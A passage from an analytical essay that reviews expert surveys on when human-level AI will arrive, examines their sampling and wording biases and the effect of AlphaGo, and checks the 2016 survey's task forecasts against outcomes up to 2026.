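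Müller and Bostrom surveyed a wider group in 2012 and 2013. They invited participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI and in two AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI. The AGI group had by far the highest response rate, at 65 per cent against 10 per cent for the Greek researchers, so it supplied 72 of the 170 answers.

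Oren Etzioni, an American AI researcher, suspected that this had made the dates too early. In March 2016 he wrote to 193 researchers whom the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had elected as fellows, and 80 answered his survey, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Edward Feigenbaum and Rodney Brooks. Walsh (2017) describes the survey in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*. Walsh had the same suspicion and ran his own survey early in 2017.

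The largest surveys recruited researchers through machine learning conferences. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading conferences in 2015. They left the topic out of the invitation so that people with strong views on it would not be more likely to reply. They compared respondents with a sample of non-respondents and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country. Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers from the same two conferences three years later. Gruetzemacher and colleagues approached people at random at three conferences in 2018, but their response rate counts only people who had already agreed to take part.

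A single year in the last column of the table is the date by which the combined answers gave the machine a 50 per cent chance of existing.

| Date and survey | Who answered | Response rate | What the machine had to do | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972, Michie | 67 computer scientists | Unknown | Show intelligence at adult human level | 27% within 20 years, 32% in 20–50, 42% later |
| 2006, Dartmouth | 123 conference participants | Unknown | Simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 19% within 50 years, 41% later, 41% never |
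| 2009, Baum and colleagues | 21 people at an AGI conference | Unknown | Pass a Turing test | 2040 |
| 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom | 35 conference participants | 41% | Reach human level | 2050 |
| 2012–13, Müller and Bostrom | 170 people in four groups | 31% | Do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| The most-cited authors in that survey | 29 people | 29% | The same | 2050 |
| March 2016, Etzioni | 80 AAAI fellows | 41% | Be much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field | 7.5% in 10–25 years, 67.5% later, 25% never |
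| May–June 2016, Grace and colleagues | 352 machine learning authors | 21% | Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| January–February 2017, Walsh | 200 AI and 101 robotics experts | Not given | Do most professions as well as a typical person | 2061 (AI), 2065 (robotics) |
| Summer 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 164 conference attendees | 40% | Do 90% or 99% of paid human tasks | 2043 (90%), 2068 (99%) |
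| Late 2019, Zhang and colleagues | 296 machine learning authors | 20% | Do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker | 2060 |

The 1972 percentages come from Muehlhauser. Müller and Bostrom give slightly different figures, but these add up to only 62, so they are probably counts of people.

### How many answered "never"

Respondents to several of these surveys were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so an answer of "never" means they thought research would not produce human-level AI, however long it continued.

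Müller and Bostrom asked respondents for the years by which HLMI would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of existing, and let them tick "never" for each. Two people ticked "never" at 10 per cent, seven at 50 per cent and 28 at 90 per cent. Respondents could tick it at 90 per cent if they saw just over a one in ten chance that HLMI would never arrive. About five in six respondents were therefore at least 90 per cent sure that it would arrive eventually, and only about one in 25 put the chance of it ever arriving below 50 per cent.

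That is strong support for "inevitable" if the respondents meant what they ticked, but some may not have. The same questionnaire asked which research approaches would contribute most to HLMI, and nearly 18 per cent, or about 30 people, chose "no method will ever contribute to this aim". At most seven of them can also have ticked "never" at 50 per cent. Unless the rest left the date blank, more than 20 people named a year for HLMI after saying that no method would ever contribute to it.

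Sceptics may also have stayed away. Hubert Dreyfus, who had spoken at one of the conferences, told the organisers "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". The organisers pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers, which gave no sign that the missing people expected later dates. But three people are hardly any evidence about the 379 who did not answer. If a quarter of those 379 would have ticked "never" at 50 per cent, the share would have been

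(7 + 95) / 549 = 0.19

or 19 per cent instead of 4.

More researchers answered "never" when the question required more of the machine. In the 2018 survey, Gruetzemacher and colleagues counted any answer above 5,000 years as "never". Of their 164 respondents, five gave such an answer for machines that could do half of all paid tasks, six for 90 per cent of tasks and 15 for 99 per cent. A quarter of the fellows Etzioni surveyed chose "never", but he had asked about superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains at practically everything, including social skills. A fellow could be sure that machines would match people at most jobs and still doubt that they would reach that level. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey had similar doubts. Assuming that HLMI already existed, they gave a median chance of only 50 per cent that machines would be far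 better than every human at most professions within the next 30 years.

The 41 per cent at Dartmouth is the highest figure and the hardest to interpret. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* repeats Muehlhauser's warnings that many of the voters were probably college students and that some may have taken "every aspect of human intelligence" to include consciousness. Another vote that day supports the idea that the wording mattered. Only 15 of 110 voters said "never" when asked when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought, compared with 50 of 123 on the question about every aspect of intelligence. Even if all 13 people missing from the smaller vote had voted "never" in the larger one, at least 22 people thought that we would one day know enough to simulate human thought, but that machines would never simulate all of human intelligence.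 Those views are consistent if intelligence includes something beyond thought, such as consciousness.

The surveys with the best samples can't show whether researchers thought HLMI was inevitable. Grace and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers to estimate the chance of HLMI by any given year. This curve always rises to 100 per cent eventually. Someone who gave a 30 per cent chance within 50 years and thought the other 70 per cent was "never" therefore appears in the results as expecting HLMI rather late. Zhang and colleagues point out this limitation.

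Most researchers who answered surveys thought human-level AI would come if research continued. The size of the minority who disagreed depends on the question asked, and perhaps even more on which researchers did not respond.

### How far away it seemed

In surveys from 2012 onwards, technical researchers usually gave human-level AI even odds of arriving within 35 to 50 years. The exception was a 25-year estimate in the 2018 survey for machines that could do 90 per cent of paid tasks. A mid-career researcher could reasonably expect to have retired before a date 40 years away.

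Surveys don't give much support to the old joke that human-level AI is always about 25 years away, or to Müller and Bostrom's statement that predictions tend to cluster around that figure whenever one asks. The median answer in 1972 was about 50 years. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, noticed that this was a longer wait than almost any later survey had found, even though early AI researchers have a reputation for absurd optimism. The poll offered only a few options, so people who meant 35 years may have chosen 50. But it covers far more people than the famous quotations do. Grace's collection of predictions had 63 respondents from this poll and only eleven other predictions from before 1980. She concluded that researchers had settled on something like the modern view within a decade and a half of the Dartmouth workshop.

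Most of the people who predicted human-level AI in about 25 or 30 years were at AGI conferences. Participants in 2009 gave 2030 for a machine that could pass the school exams of a nine-year-old, 2040 for the Turing test and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel prize. AI Impacts reports that their dates moved by only a few years when the organisers asked them to imagine $100 billion of extra funding. Some copies of the survey said $1 billion because of a typing error.

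A median also hides how unsure people were. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median date for a 50 per cent chance of HLMI was 2040, but the mean was 2081, because answers could be no earlier than 2012 but as late as 5000. Their median respondent gave HLMI a 10 per cent chance by 2022. Grace and colleagues' combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better than people within nine years, by 2025. So even the researchers who thought human-level AI was distant did not, on the whole, rule out its coming soon, though few of them acted as though they believed there was a one-in-ten chance of something so important.

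Walsh's two groups of experts gave median dates of 2109 and 2118 for a 90 per cent chance of HLMI. The last date they could choose was 2100, so more than half of each group must have chosen one of the two remaining options, "after 2100" or "never".

Prominent researchers gave even later dates, on average, when a writer asked them in person. Martin Ford collected 18 dates for his book of interviews, *Architects of Intelligence* (2018). They ranged from 2029 (Ray Kurzweil) to 2200 (Rodney Brooks), with a mean of 2099. The comparable figure from Müller and Bostrom is their mean, 2081. Ford chose his subjects for their fame, and 18 is a small number, but two years after AlphaGo their average date for human-level AI was still about 80 years away.

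People outside the field expected human-level AI much sooner. Walsh put his question to 548 readers of an article on a news website, and their median date was 2039, over twenty years before the experts'. The readers were not a random sample of the public, since the article was about a program that had just beaten some of the world's best poker players. But the result suggests that people came to think of human-level AI as distant by working on AI.

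### How much the wording mattered

Grace and colleagues asked most of their respondents about HLMI and the rest about full automation of labour, which they defined as the point when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is made of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could also do every occupation. Yet the combined forecast was 45 years for all tasks (HLMI) and 122 years for all occupations. The forecasts for a 10 per cent chance were 9 years and 20 years.

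The answers about single jobs were even odder. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to beat people at every task in 30 years, at every occupation in 104, and at AI research in 109. The last two answers contradict each other, because AI research is itself an occupation. Small samples could explain that five-year difference, but not the gap between 30 and 104 years.

Perhaps "task" makes people think of translating a page or folding a shirt, while "occupation" makes them think of the hardest job they know, which for an AI researcher may well be their own. Whatever the reason, it seems unlikely that many respondents already had a date in mind. They worked one out when asked, and the question affected how they did it.

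Even the order of years and probabilities changes the result. Some people got a *fixed-probability* question, such as "In how many years will there be a 50 per cent chance?" Others got a *fixed-years* question, such as "How likely is it within 20 years?" Both ask for points on the same curve. Zhang and colleagues write that fixed probabilities produced waits 57 per cent shorter. Their own regression implies somewhat less. The coefficient is −0.57 on the logarithm of the wait, and

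e^(−0.57) = 0.57

so the wait was 57 per cent *as long*, or 43 per cent shorter. A person who would have said 60 years under one wording would say about 34 under the other. Nobody knows which wording gives better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues simply averaged the two. Zhang and colleagues also caution that none of their regression results would survive a correction for testing so many variables at once, though the 2016 survey had found the same effect.

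Forecasts also depend on what counts as success. In the 2018 survey, the median wait was 25 years for machines that could do 90 per cent of paid tasks and 50 years for machines that could do 99 per cent. The wait for 90 per cent rose to 32.5 years when a single broadly capable system had to do the tasks, rather than a collection of narrow ones.

Robin Hanson asked AI researchers he met how far their own subfield had come in the past 20 years, as a share of the distance to human ability, rather than asking them for dates. According to AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), they generally said less than 10 per cent, and only one had noticed any acceleration. At a steady 10 per cent every 20 years, reaching human ability would take 200 years in total. Hanson's sample was small and informal, and the calculation fails if progress speeds up. But researchers know more about the past of their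 own subfield than about the future of other subfields, which is a decent reason to take his question seriously.

Researchers put human-level AI decades away under all of these wordings, so their answers support the description "distant." But a ten-year difference between two surveys is evidence that researchers changed their estimates only if both surveys asked the same thing in the same way.

### Asia and North America

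Forecasts in the 2016 survey also differed widely by where respondents had taken their first degree. Those who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. For the two countries with the most respondents, the figures were 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. Grace and colleagues found that seniority and citations made no detectable difference.

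Researchers from the two regions agreed about the near future, expecting machines to be able to drive trucks in a little over ten years. Their forecasts differed by about ten years on when machines could do the work of surgeons and retail salespeople, and by 64 years on full automation. Zhang and colleagues again found that people who had studied in Asia predicted shorter waits, though the difference was smaller.

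No one has a good explanation for the regional difference. Müller and Bostrom had published no regional figures before the match in Seoul, so their survey can't show whether the match made a bigger impression in East Asia, where Go is most popular. The agreement about trucks suggests that respondents agreed on what current methods could do and disagreed about what would happen after them, where nobody had much evidence.

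The 44-year gap between Asian and North American forecasts also makes it risky to compare surveys. If one sample has ten percentage points more people from Asia and ten fewer from North America, its average predicted wait will be about four years shorter even if nobody has changed their mind.

### Before and after the match

Researchers surveyed after March 2016 gave later dates for human-level AI than those surveyed before, the opposite of what we would expect if AlphaGo had convinced them it was near. Walsh used Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI so that he could compare the results, and his AI experts gave a date of 2061, compared with 2040 in the earlier survey. AI Impacts noticed that the dates in the 2016 survey were also later than those in comparable earlier surveys, although the 2016 survey used a more demanding definition.

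Much of that 21-year difference comes from the AGI enthusiasts in the earlier sample. The most-cited authors are a better match for Walsh's experts, and they had said 2050. That is still 11 years earlier than Walsh's AI experts and 15 years earlier than his robotics experts, but there were only 29 of those authors, and the two questionnaires worked differently. Müller and Bostrom let people enter any year up to 5000. Walsh offered a menu with nothing between 2050 and 2075, so his medians of 2061 and 2065 are estimates of where the middle person would fall in that gap. His respondents had also just judged which of 70 occupations machines could take over, which may have reminded them how hard some jobs are.

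The surveys show no sign that AlphaGo made researchers more optimistic, though they don't show that it made them more pessimistic either. This is some evidence against the view that the match transformed expert opinion. If the match brought the dates given by Walsh's AI experts forward by ten years, they must have expected HLMI in about 2071 beforehand. That can't be ruled out, because nobody had asked them before the match.

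Etzioni's survey doesn't show how AlphaGo affected this belief, because he ran it in the month of the match and his "more than 25 years" option covered forecasts of superintelligence in both 2042 and 3000. Grace and colleagues' survey is more useful because its respondents answered between seven and fifteen weeks after Lee Sedol's defeat. Although two-thirds of them thought machine learning had progressed faster in the second half of their careers than in the first, and only a tenth thought the opposite, they still put HLMI 45 years away.

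In 2019, Zhang and colleagues checked whether researchers had changed their minds by writing again to all 352 respondents from 2016 and repeating the original definition of human-level AI. They could match the answers of 49. This group's date for a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI had moved from 2062 to 2076, or from 46 years away to 57.

The shift is poor evidence of growing pessimism. With only 49 people, a change of that size could easily be chance, and the overall tests were not significant. The change also appeared in only one half of the panel. People asked how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years gave lower chances than before (p = 0.03), while the answers of people asked to name years barely changed (p = 0.86).

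The panel also cannot measure the effect of the match, because both rounds came after it. If researchers had brought their dates forward in March 2016, the first round would already include the change, and if the excitement then wore off, the results would look much as they do. The panel does cover the three years in which AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and the programs that beat leading players at poker and StarCraft appeared, and the people surveyed did not bring their dates forward over that period.

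The new respondents in 2019 gave a date of 2060, close to the 2058 that Zhang and colleagues get when they combine the 2016 answers by the same method. The 2019 definition was easier to meet, since machines had to do only 90 per cent of tasks and beat only the median worker, so one would normally expect an earlier date. In AI Impacts' list, the median for this series of surveys does not become clearly earlier until 2023.

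Researchers became more optimistic about particular achievements. Respondents in 2019 gave earlier dates than those in 2016 for 13 of the 18 milestones that appeared in both surveys, even though the 2019 survey asked when a milestone would be achieved in public and the 2016 survey asked only when it would be feasible. The predicted date for a program that could write a bestselling novel moved about 25 years earlier, from 2059 to 2034, and the date for matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition moved 29 years earlier.

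Yet this did not change the forecast date for human-level AI. Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between how early people expected the milestones and how early they expected HLMI. That is hard to reconcile with the overtaking argument, in which each domain that machines master brings human-level AI closer. Most of these researchers seem to have kept their forecasts for particular tasks separate from their forecast for human-level AI.

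## How the forecasts compare with what happened after 2020

The researchers who answered the 2016 survey predicted when AI would reach human level and when it would be able to do each of 32 specific tasks. It is too early to check the 2061 forecast for human-level AI, but ten years after the survey, many of the forecasts for single tasks have either come true or failed.

### Eight tasks from the 2016 survey

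Grace and colleagues asked when each task would be *feasible*, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Each due date below is the median predicted wait added to May and June 2016, when people answered.

| Task (the survey's own words in quotation marks) | Median wait | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best human players" | 3 years | Mid-2019 | Not done by 2023 |
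| "Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker" | 3.6 years | Start of 2020 | Done in 2019 |
| "Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" | 5.6 years | Early 2022 | Not done by 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players at least half the time, from video of the screen | 6 years | Mid-2022 | Not done by 2023 |
| Write a high-school history essay "that would receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors" | 9.6 years | Early 2026 | Done in 2023 |
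| Beat the best Go players after "training only on as many games" as they have played | 17.6 years | Early 2034 | Not done by 2023 |
| "Perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition" | 33.8 years | 2050 | Done in late 2025 |
| "Routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems" fit for top journals, "including generating the theorems to prove" | 43.4 years | 2059 | Partly done in 2026 |

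The outcomes up to 2023 come from Levermore (2023) and Alexander (*Through a Glass Darkly*), who each graded the whole list that year. The dates forecast for Angry Birds, laundry and StarCraft had already passed without AI achieving those tasks, so the forecasts were too early whatever has happened since. Companies have demonstrated robots that fold clothes, but the laundry forecast requires a robot to match an ordinary shop employee in both quality and speed.

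StarCraft 2 is a video game in which players manage an army in real time. In 2019 DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached the game's top league, but it received the positions of units as data rather than from the screen image, and nobody showed that it could beat the very best players half the time. DeepMind then moved on to other work. The task may have stayed undone partly because no one kept trying, and any grading that assumes an undone task was impossible would miss this.

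The Go task is the closest to AlphaGo's achievement, and it shows how different the program's learning was from a person's. According to the survey, Lee Sedol had played about 50,000 games in his life. If AlphaGo Zero played at an even rate, it needed nearly 2.5 million games, about fifty times Lee's total, to overtake the version that had beaten him.

Levermore judged in February 2023 that programs could not yet write the essay, and Alexander counted it as done later that year. Alexander thought this forecast was exactly right, because he took the median wait to be seven years. That figure comes only from respondents who were asked to name a year. Including those asked for probabilities gives the 9.6 years in the table, which makes the forecast almost three years too late. The difference is larger for Go, where the two methods give 8.5 and 17.6 years.

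The Putnam competition is a six-hour mathematics exam for North American undergraduates. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports that a language model from China scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, on which the best student scored 90. But those problems had been public for almost a year, so the model's training data could have included solutions to them.

The December 2025 contest was a cleaner test. The start-up Axiom received each set of problems from an official proctor after that part of the exam had begun, according to its *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026). Its program solved all 12 problems, with proofs that a computer checked line by line. Only eight of the solutions arrived within the exam's time limit, and one problem took 518 minutes. Those eight would have been worth 80 points, while the best student scored 110, according to MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell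 Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026). The survey question set no time limit, so the task counts as done, about 24 years earlier than forecast.

### Has AI met the mathematics research milestone?

AI improved very quickly at research mathematics during 2026. In June the best system got six or seven out of ten research-level problems right, according to *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). On 1 August OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, nobody had made progress on their main questions for at least a decade. In September *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported that OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids.

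Then in early October OpenAI released 722 papers with solutions its AI had created, according to The Information's *How OpenAI Beat Math*. One proves that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. If they did, prime numbers would behave very differently from what mathematicians expect. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal and others had tried for decades to rule them out.

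Results on this scale count as "routinely", and the best are clearly good enough for top journals. Whether they count as "autonomously" is more doubtful. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that people worked with the same model to turn the August arguments into manuscripts. Finding the ten solutions would have cost about $2,000, or $200 a problem, at the prices OpenAI charged for an existing model.

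The biggest gap is "generating the theorems to prove". Mathematicians had posed the famous problems, sometimes generations earlier. A program has to invent many intermediate statements on the way to a hard proof, but the survey's wording seems to require deciding what is worth proving as well. Axiom similarly distinguishes competition problems, which come with a statement to prove, from research, in which people introduce definitions and build theories.

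On a strict reading, the milestone has not been met. But respondents expected the full milestone in 2059, and the part that sounded hardest was achieved 33 years earlier.

### Where the researchers went wrong

For short waits, the 2016 respondents did fairly well. Levermore gave them a *Brier score*, which is the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. If every wait had been one and a half times as long, their score would have been 0.27, and if every wait had been shorter by the same factor, 0.29. So they were about right on the overall speed. Randomly swapping the dates between tasks gave 0.31, which suggests they also had some idea of which tasks would come first.

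But this grading was done too early to show their largest errors. In February 2023 no program had matched the best Putnam entrants, so a forecast of 2050 for that milestone would have scored well, even though it later proved wrong.

Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected at writing text and computer code, and more slowly at games and robotics. The respondents had just seen AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and they expected AI to succeed at Angry Birds, poker and StarCraft within six years. Perhaps AlphaGo made them overconfident about games, but DeepMind's Atari results could have had the same effect, and there is no earlier survey for comparison.

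Hans Moravec's landscape of human abilities was slightly more accurate. He put theorem proving in the foothills, which he expected machines to reach before the peaks of social interaction and hand-eye coordination. But ChatGPT held fluent conversations in late 2022, three years before any program matched the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition. Moravec was right that handling objects would be hard for machines, but wrong about social interaction, at least if conversation is a fair sample of what he meant by it.

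Ilya Sutskever was too optimistic about robotics. In the July 2017 email in which he gave AGI a chance of arriving from 2021, he also expected that within three years robotics would be "completely solved", AI would prove a long-standing theorem, and chatbots would be convincing. The chatbots came over two years late and the proof about six years late. Robotics is still unsolved. OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2021, explaining that it could make faster progress in fields with more data.

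When AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, the forecasts were much less accurate. Alexander counted nine tasks that AI had done by 2023, all earlier than the new respondents expected. Some were already done when the survey went out, such as winning at poker, which respondents forecast for 2027 but a program had done in 2019. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey closed and completed five more tasks that respondents had expected to take four to ten years.

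Alexander suggests that people choose a number of years to express how hard a task sounds, so "about six years" would mean the same thing in 2016 as in 2022. If the task is then done in 2023, the 2016 forecast is off by only one year and the 2022 forecast by five. His figures give this some support. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date moved back three years, half as far as it would have if people had kept giving the same number of years. If he is right, the 2016 forecasts succeeded partly by luck.

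### When the dates for human-level AI moved

The surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023 used almost the same questions, and kept the 2016 definitions of HLMI (every task) and full automation of labour (every occupation). Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give these dates for a 50 per cent chance:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
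| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence as 2059, 37 years away. Researchers had barely changed the date in the previous six years, which included AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and GPT-3. They then brought it forward by 13 years in about 16 months, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

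A different mix of respondents probably doesn't explain the change. The 2023 survey had nearly four times as many respondents and drew on six publication venues instead of two, but researchers from the new venues gave similar answers to those from the original two. The wording of the question can't explain the change either. In 2023, those asked for probabilities put HLMI 34 years away and those asked for years put it 17 years away, and even the longer wait was shorter than the combined figure for 2022.

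Respondents' forecasts for individual tasks moved only one year earlier on average between 2022 and 2023. For most tasks, the 2023 forecasts were later than those from 2016, even though the forecast for all tasks together was 14 years earlier. Respondents therefore did not reach the new overall date by adding up their forecasts for individual tasks. A machine that could talk seems to have changed their general impression of how close human-level AI was, without changing much of their views on the steps towards it.

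The 2116 date for automating every occupation is the best survey evidence that many researchers still think full automation is remote. But respondents first had to name a job they expected to be among the last that machines could take over, and picturing the hardest case would lead anyone to give a later date. The survey also asked respondents how much of the distance to human ability their own subfield had covered during their time in it. Extrapolating from the answers gave a median of 19 more years. When Robin Hanson informally asked a version of this question about ten years earlier, the answers implied about two centuries.

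Some of the best-known researchers changed their minds at about the same time. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 and told The New York Times that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". That month he guessed 5 to 20 years, without much confidence.

Hinton's reason was close to the exception he had allowed in 2016, that the artificial learning rule might be better than the brain's. By 2023 he thought language models had at most about a trillion parameters, far fewer than the brain has connections. Yet they held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person, so he thought their learning rule was perhaps better. Copies of a program can also share what each has learned, which brains can't do. He had once thought it would be a very long time before computers understood jokes, but a Google language model could now explain them.

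Yoshua Bengio told the US Senate in July 2023 that he and other researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could come within a few years or decades. Like Hinton, he was reacting to language models.

DeepMind's founders had less need to revise their forecasts. Shane Legg still gives even odds of AGI by 2028, although he now means a "minimal" AGI. In the June 2026 conversation published by McDowell, Demis Hassabis expected AGI in 2030, plus or minus a year, which matches the 20 years he remembers estimating in 2010. He also thought AGI might have come ten years later if the work had been organised as the single project he had hoped for.

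The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gave even earlier dates in November 2026. In its "Q3.5 Timelines Update", all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development substantially. Previously, even the author with the earliest date had given this only a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029. The authors put the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

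Their main evidence was an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. This is sensible evidence to use, since such a speed-up is the first step in I. J. Good's argument about machines that design better machines, but it is hard to measure. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the group's earlier forecasts with what had happened. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. The speed-up in AI research was behind, primarily because the group had revised its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. The November forecast therefore depends most on a quantity that the group had already had to re-estimate.

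### The case for a longer wait

As of late 2026, AI can converse, write software and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. There are still reasons to expect human-level AI to take much longer than Hassabis or the AI Futures Project think.

The most impressive results come from areas where a computer can check the answer, an advantage Andrej Karpathy had pointed out in Go. If recent progress depends on automatic checking, it is weak evidence of how AI will do at work that can't be checked this way, such as negotiating a merger.

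Rodney Brooks made a related argument about hands in a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He objected to companies training robots on video of people doing chores, because video has no information about touch. Human dexterity depends heavily on touch, and the human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. Language models had the whole internet to learn from, but nobody has collected anything similar for touch.

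In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader argument that distinguishes what a system can do in a test, what it can do reliably in a job, and how fast organisations change to use it. Passing the bar exam, for example, doesn't show that a program can do a lawyer's daily work. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace. Economists also seem unimpressed. Hassabis complained at Stanford that they keep asking him where AI shows up in GDP.

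Even the results in mathematics give sceptics some support. Brumfiel reports that OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem taught mathematicians little, which looks like a good example of the gap Brooks described between performance and competence.

The argument from adoption is strong, but it is about when machines will do the work, and surveys since 2016 have asked when they *could* do it. The later surveys told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption." It is quite possible that AI will be able to do most jobs in 2030 and that people will still be doing them in 2050. The complaint about explanation is weaker than it was in September. Within weeks of OpenAI's proof about Landau–Siegel zeros, mathematicians were posting simpler versions, including a three-page one by a Cambridge undergraduate. Ben Green of Oxford got a particularly elegant version by talking to OpenAI's model,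 and wrote that he claimed "no human originality" for it.

The arguments about checking and touch are harder to answer. HLMI requires *every* task, so a machine that proves theorems but can't fold shirts as fast as a shop assistant does not qualify. Respondents in 2016 predicted 5.6 years for folding laundry and 33.8 for the Putnam competition, so anyone who now predicts when machines will do the remaining tasks from how hard they seem should expect to be much too early or much too late.

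Much of the disagreement is about whether AI that can do AI research would soon remove the other obstacles. If thousands of automated researchers can invent better robot hands and ways to learn tasks whose results are hard to check, AI may be able to do the remaining tasks within a few years. If those problems require slow experiments in the physical world, each may have to be solved separately, and human-level AI could still be decades away even if the forecast for 2027 is right about AI research.

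### Did AlphaGo begin the modern era of AI?

On the tenth anniversary of the match in Seoul, Hassabis wrote that AlphaGo's victory heralded the modern era of AI. Whether he is right depends on how current systems learn and the order in which researchers added their parts.

Language models came first. GPT-3 learned from a huge collection of human writing, without self-play, tree search or a reward for winning. Its network was a *transformer*, a design that Google researchers published in 2017 for translating languages. OpenAI made ChatGPT by adding a modest amount of reinforcement learning, in which people compared answers and training made the preferred kind more likely.

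Methods like AlphaGo's became important from 2024, when companies began releasing *reasoning models*, which write out a long attempt at a problem before they answer. In training, the model tries many problems in mathematics and programming, a computer checks the results, and the steps in successful attempts are made more probable. DeepMind had trained the first AlphaGo's policy network in much the same way, making its moves more probable after a win. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which could start with random moves, a language model must first learn from human text, because random words would almost never form a correct proof to reward.

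Search has also returned. For its hardest problems, *DeepSeekMath-V2* starts with 64 candidate proofs and generates 64 checks of each. It keeps the proofs with the best average scores, tries to improve them, and repeats the process. Generating proofs and evaluating them are separate tasks, much as AlphaGo used a policy network to propose moves and a value network to evaluate positions.

*LEAP* (2026) describes a program that breaks a theorem into smaller statements and keeps several alternative plans for proving it. The program proves the theorem once it has proved every statement in any one plan. It saves whatever it proves so that other plans can use it. The program solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, with a total running time of 822 minutes, compared with 2,682 for Axiom's.

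Hassabis can therefore point to later systems that built on AlphaGo, including AlphaProof. He says that a version of Google's Gemini model reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with an approach inspired by AlphaGo, and that the latest Gemini models use some of AlphaGo's techniques. He also recalls that DeepMind began AlphaFold, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as soon as the team got back from Seoul. But AlphaFold, which won him a share of a Nobel Prize, learned from about 150,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out by experiment, so AlphaGo gave the project mostly confidence and people.

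Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Facebook, held a different view in 2016. He said that if intelligence were a cake, reinforcement learning would be only the cherry on top. Most of the cake would be *unsupervised learning*, in which a program learns from raw data without labels or rewards, and he said nobody yet knew how to do it. Language models learn in roughly this way when they are trained to predict text. LeCun's analogy fits the order of events after 2020 better than AlphaGo does, although he has since become a prominent critic of language models.

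OpenAI could have built GPT-3 much as it did even if nobody had ever written a Go program. Without language models, there would be no reasoning models, and AlphaProof would have lacked one of its two main parts. Reinforcement learning and tree search were older than AlphaGo, but AlphaGo showed that they could work together with large neural networks on a very hard problem. That was a major contribution to the systems that now prove theorems, but a minor one to the chatbots that led researchers to change their forecasts in 2023.

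AlphaGo may have mattered more through the people it influenced, such as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. Reasoning models might have arrived later if he and others had worked on something else, but it is impossible to know how much later.

Hassabis concedes much to the other side. He told his Stanford audience that how well transformers work for language was probably the only scientific surprise of the past 15 years. He had not expected that a program could learn language from the internet alone, without acting in a real or simulated world. DeepMind had spent its first decade training programs to act in simulated worlds, mostly games.
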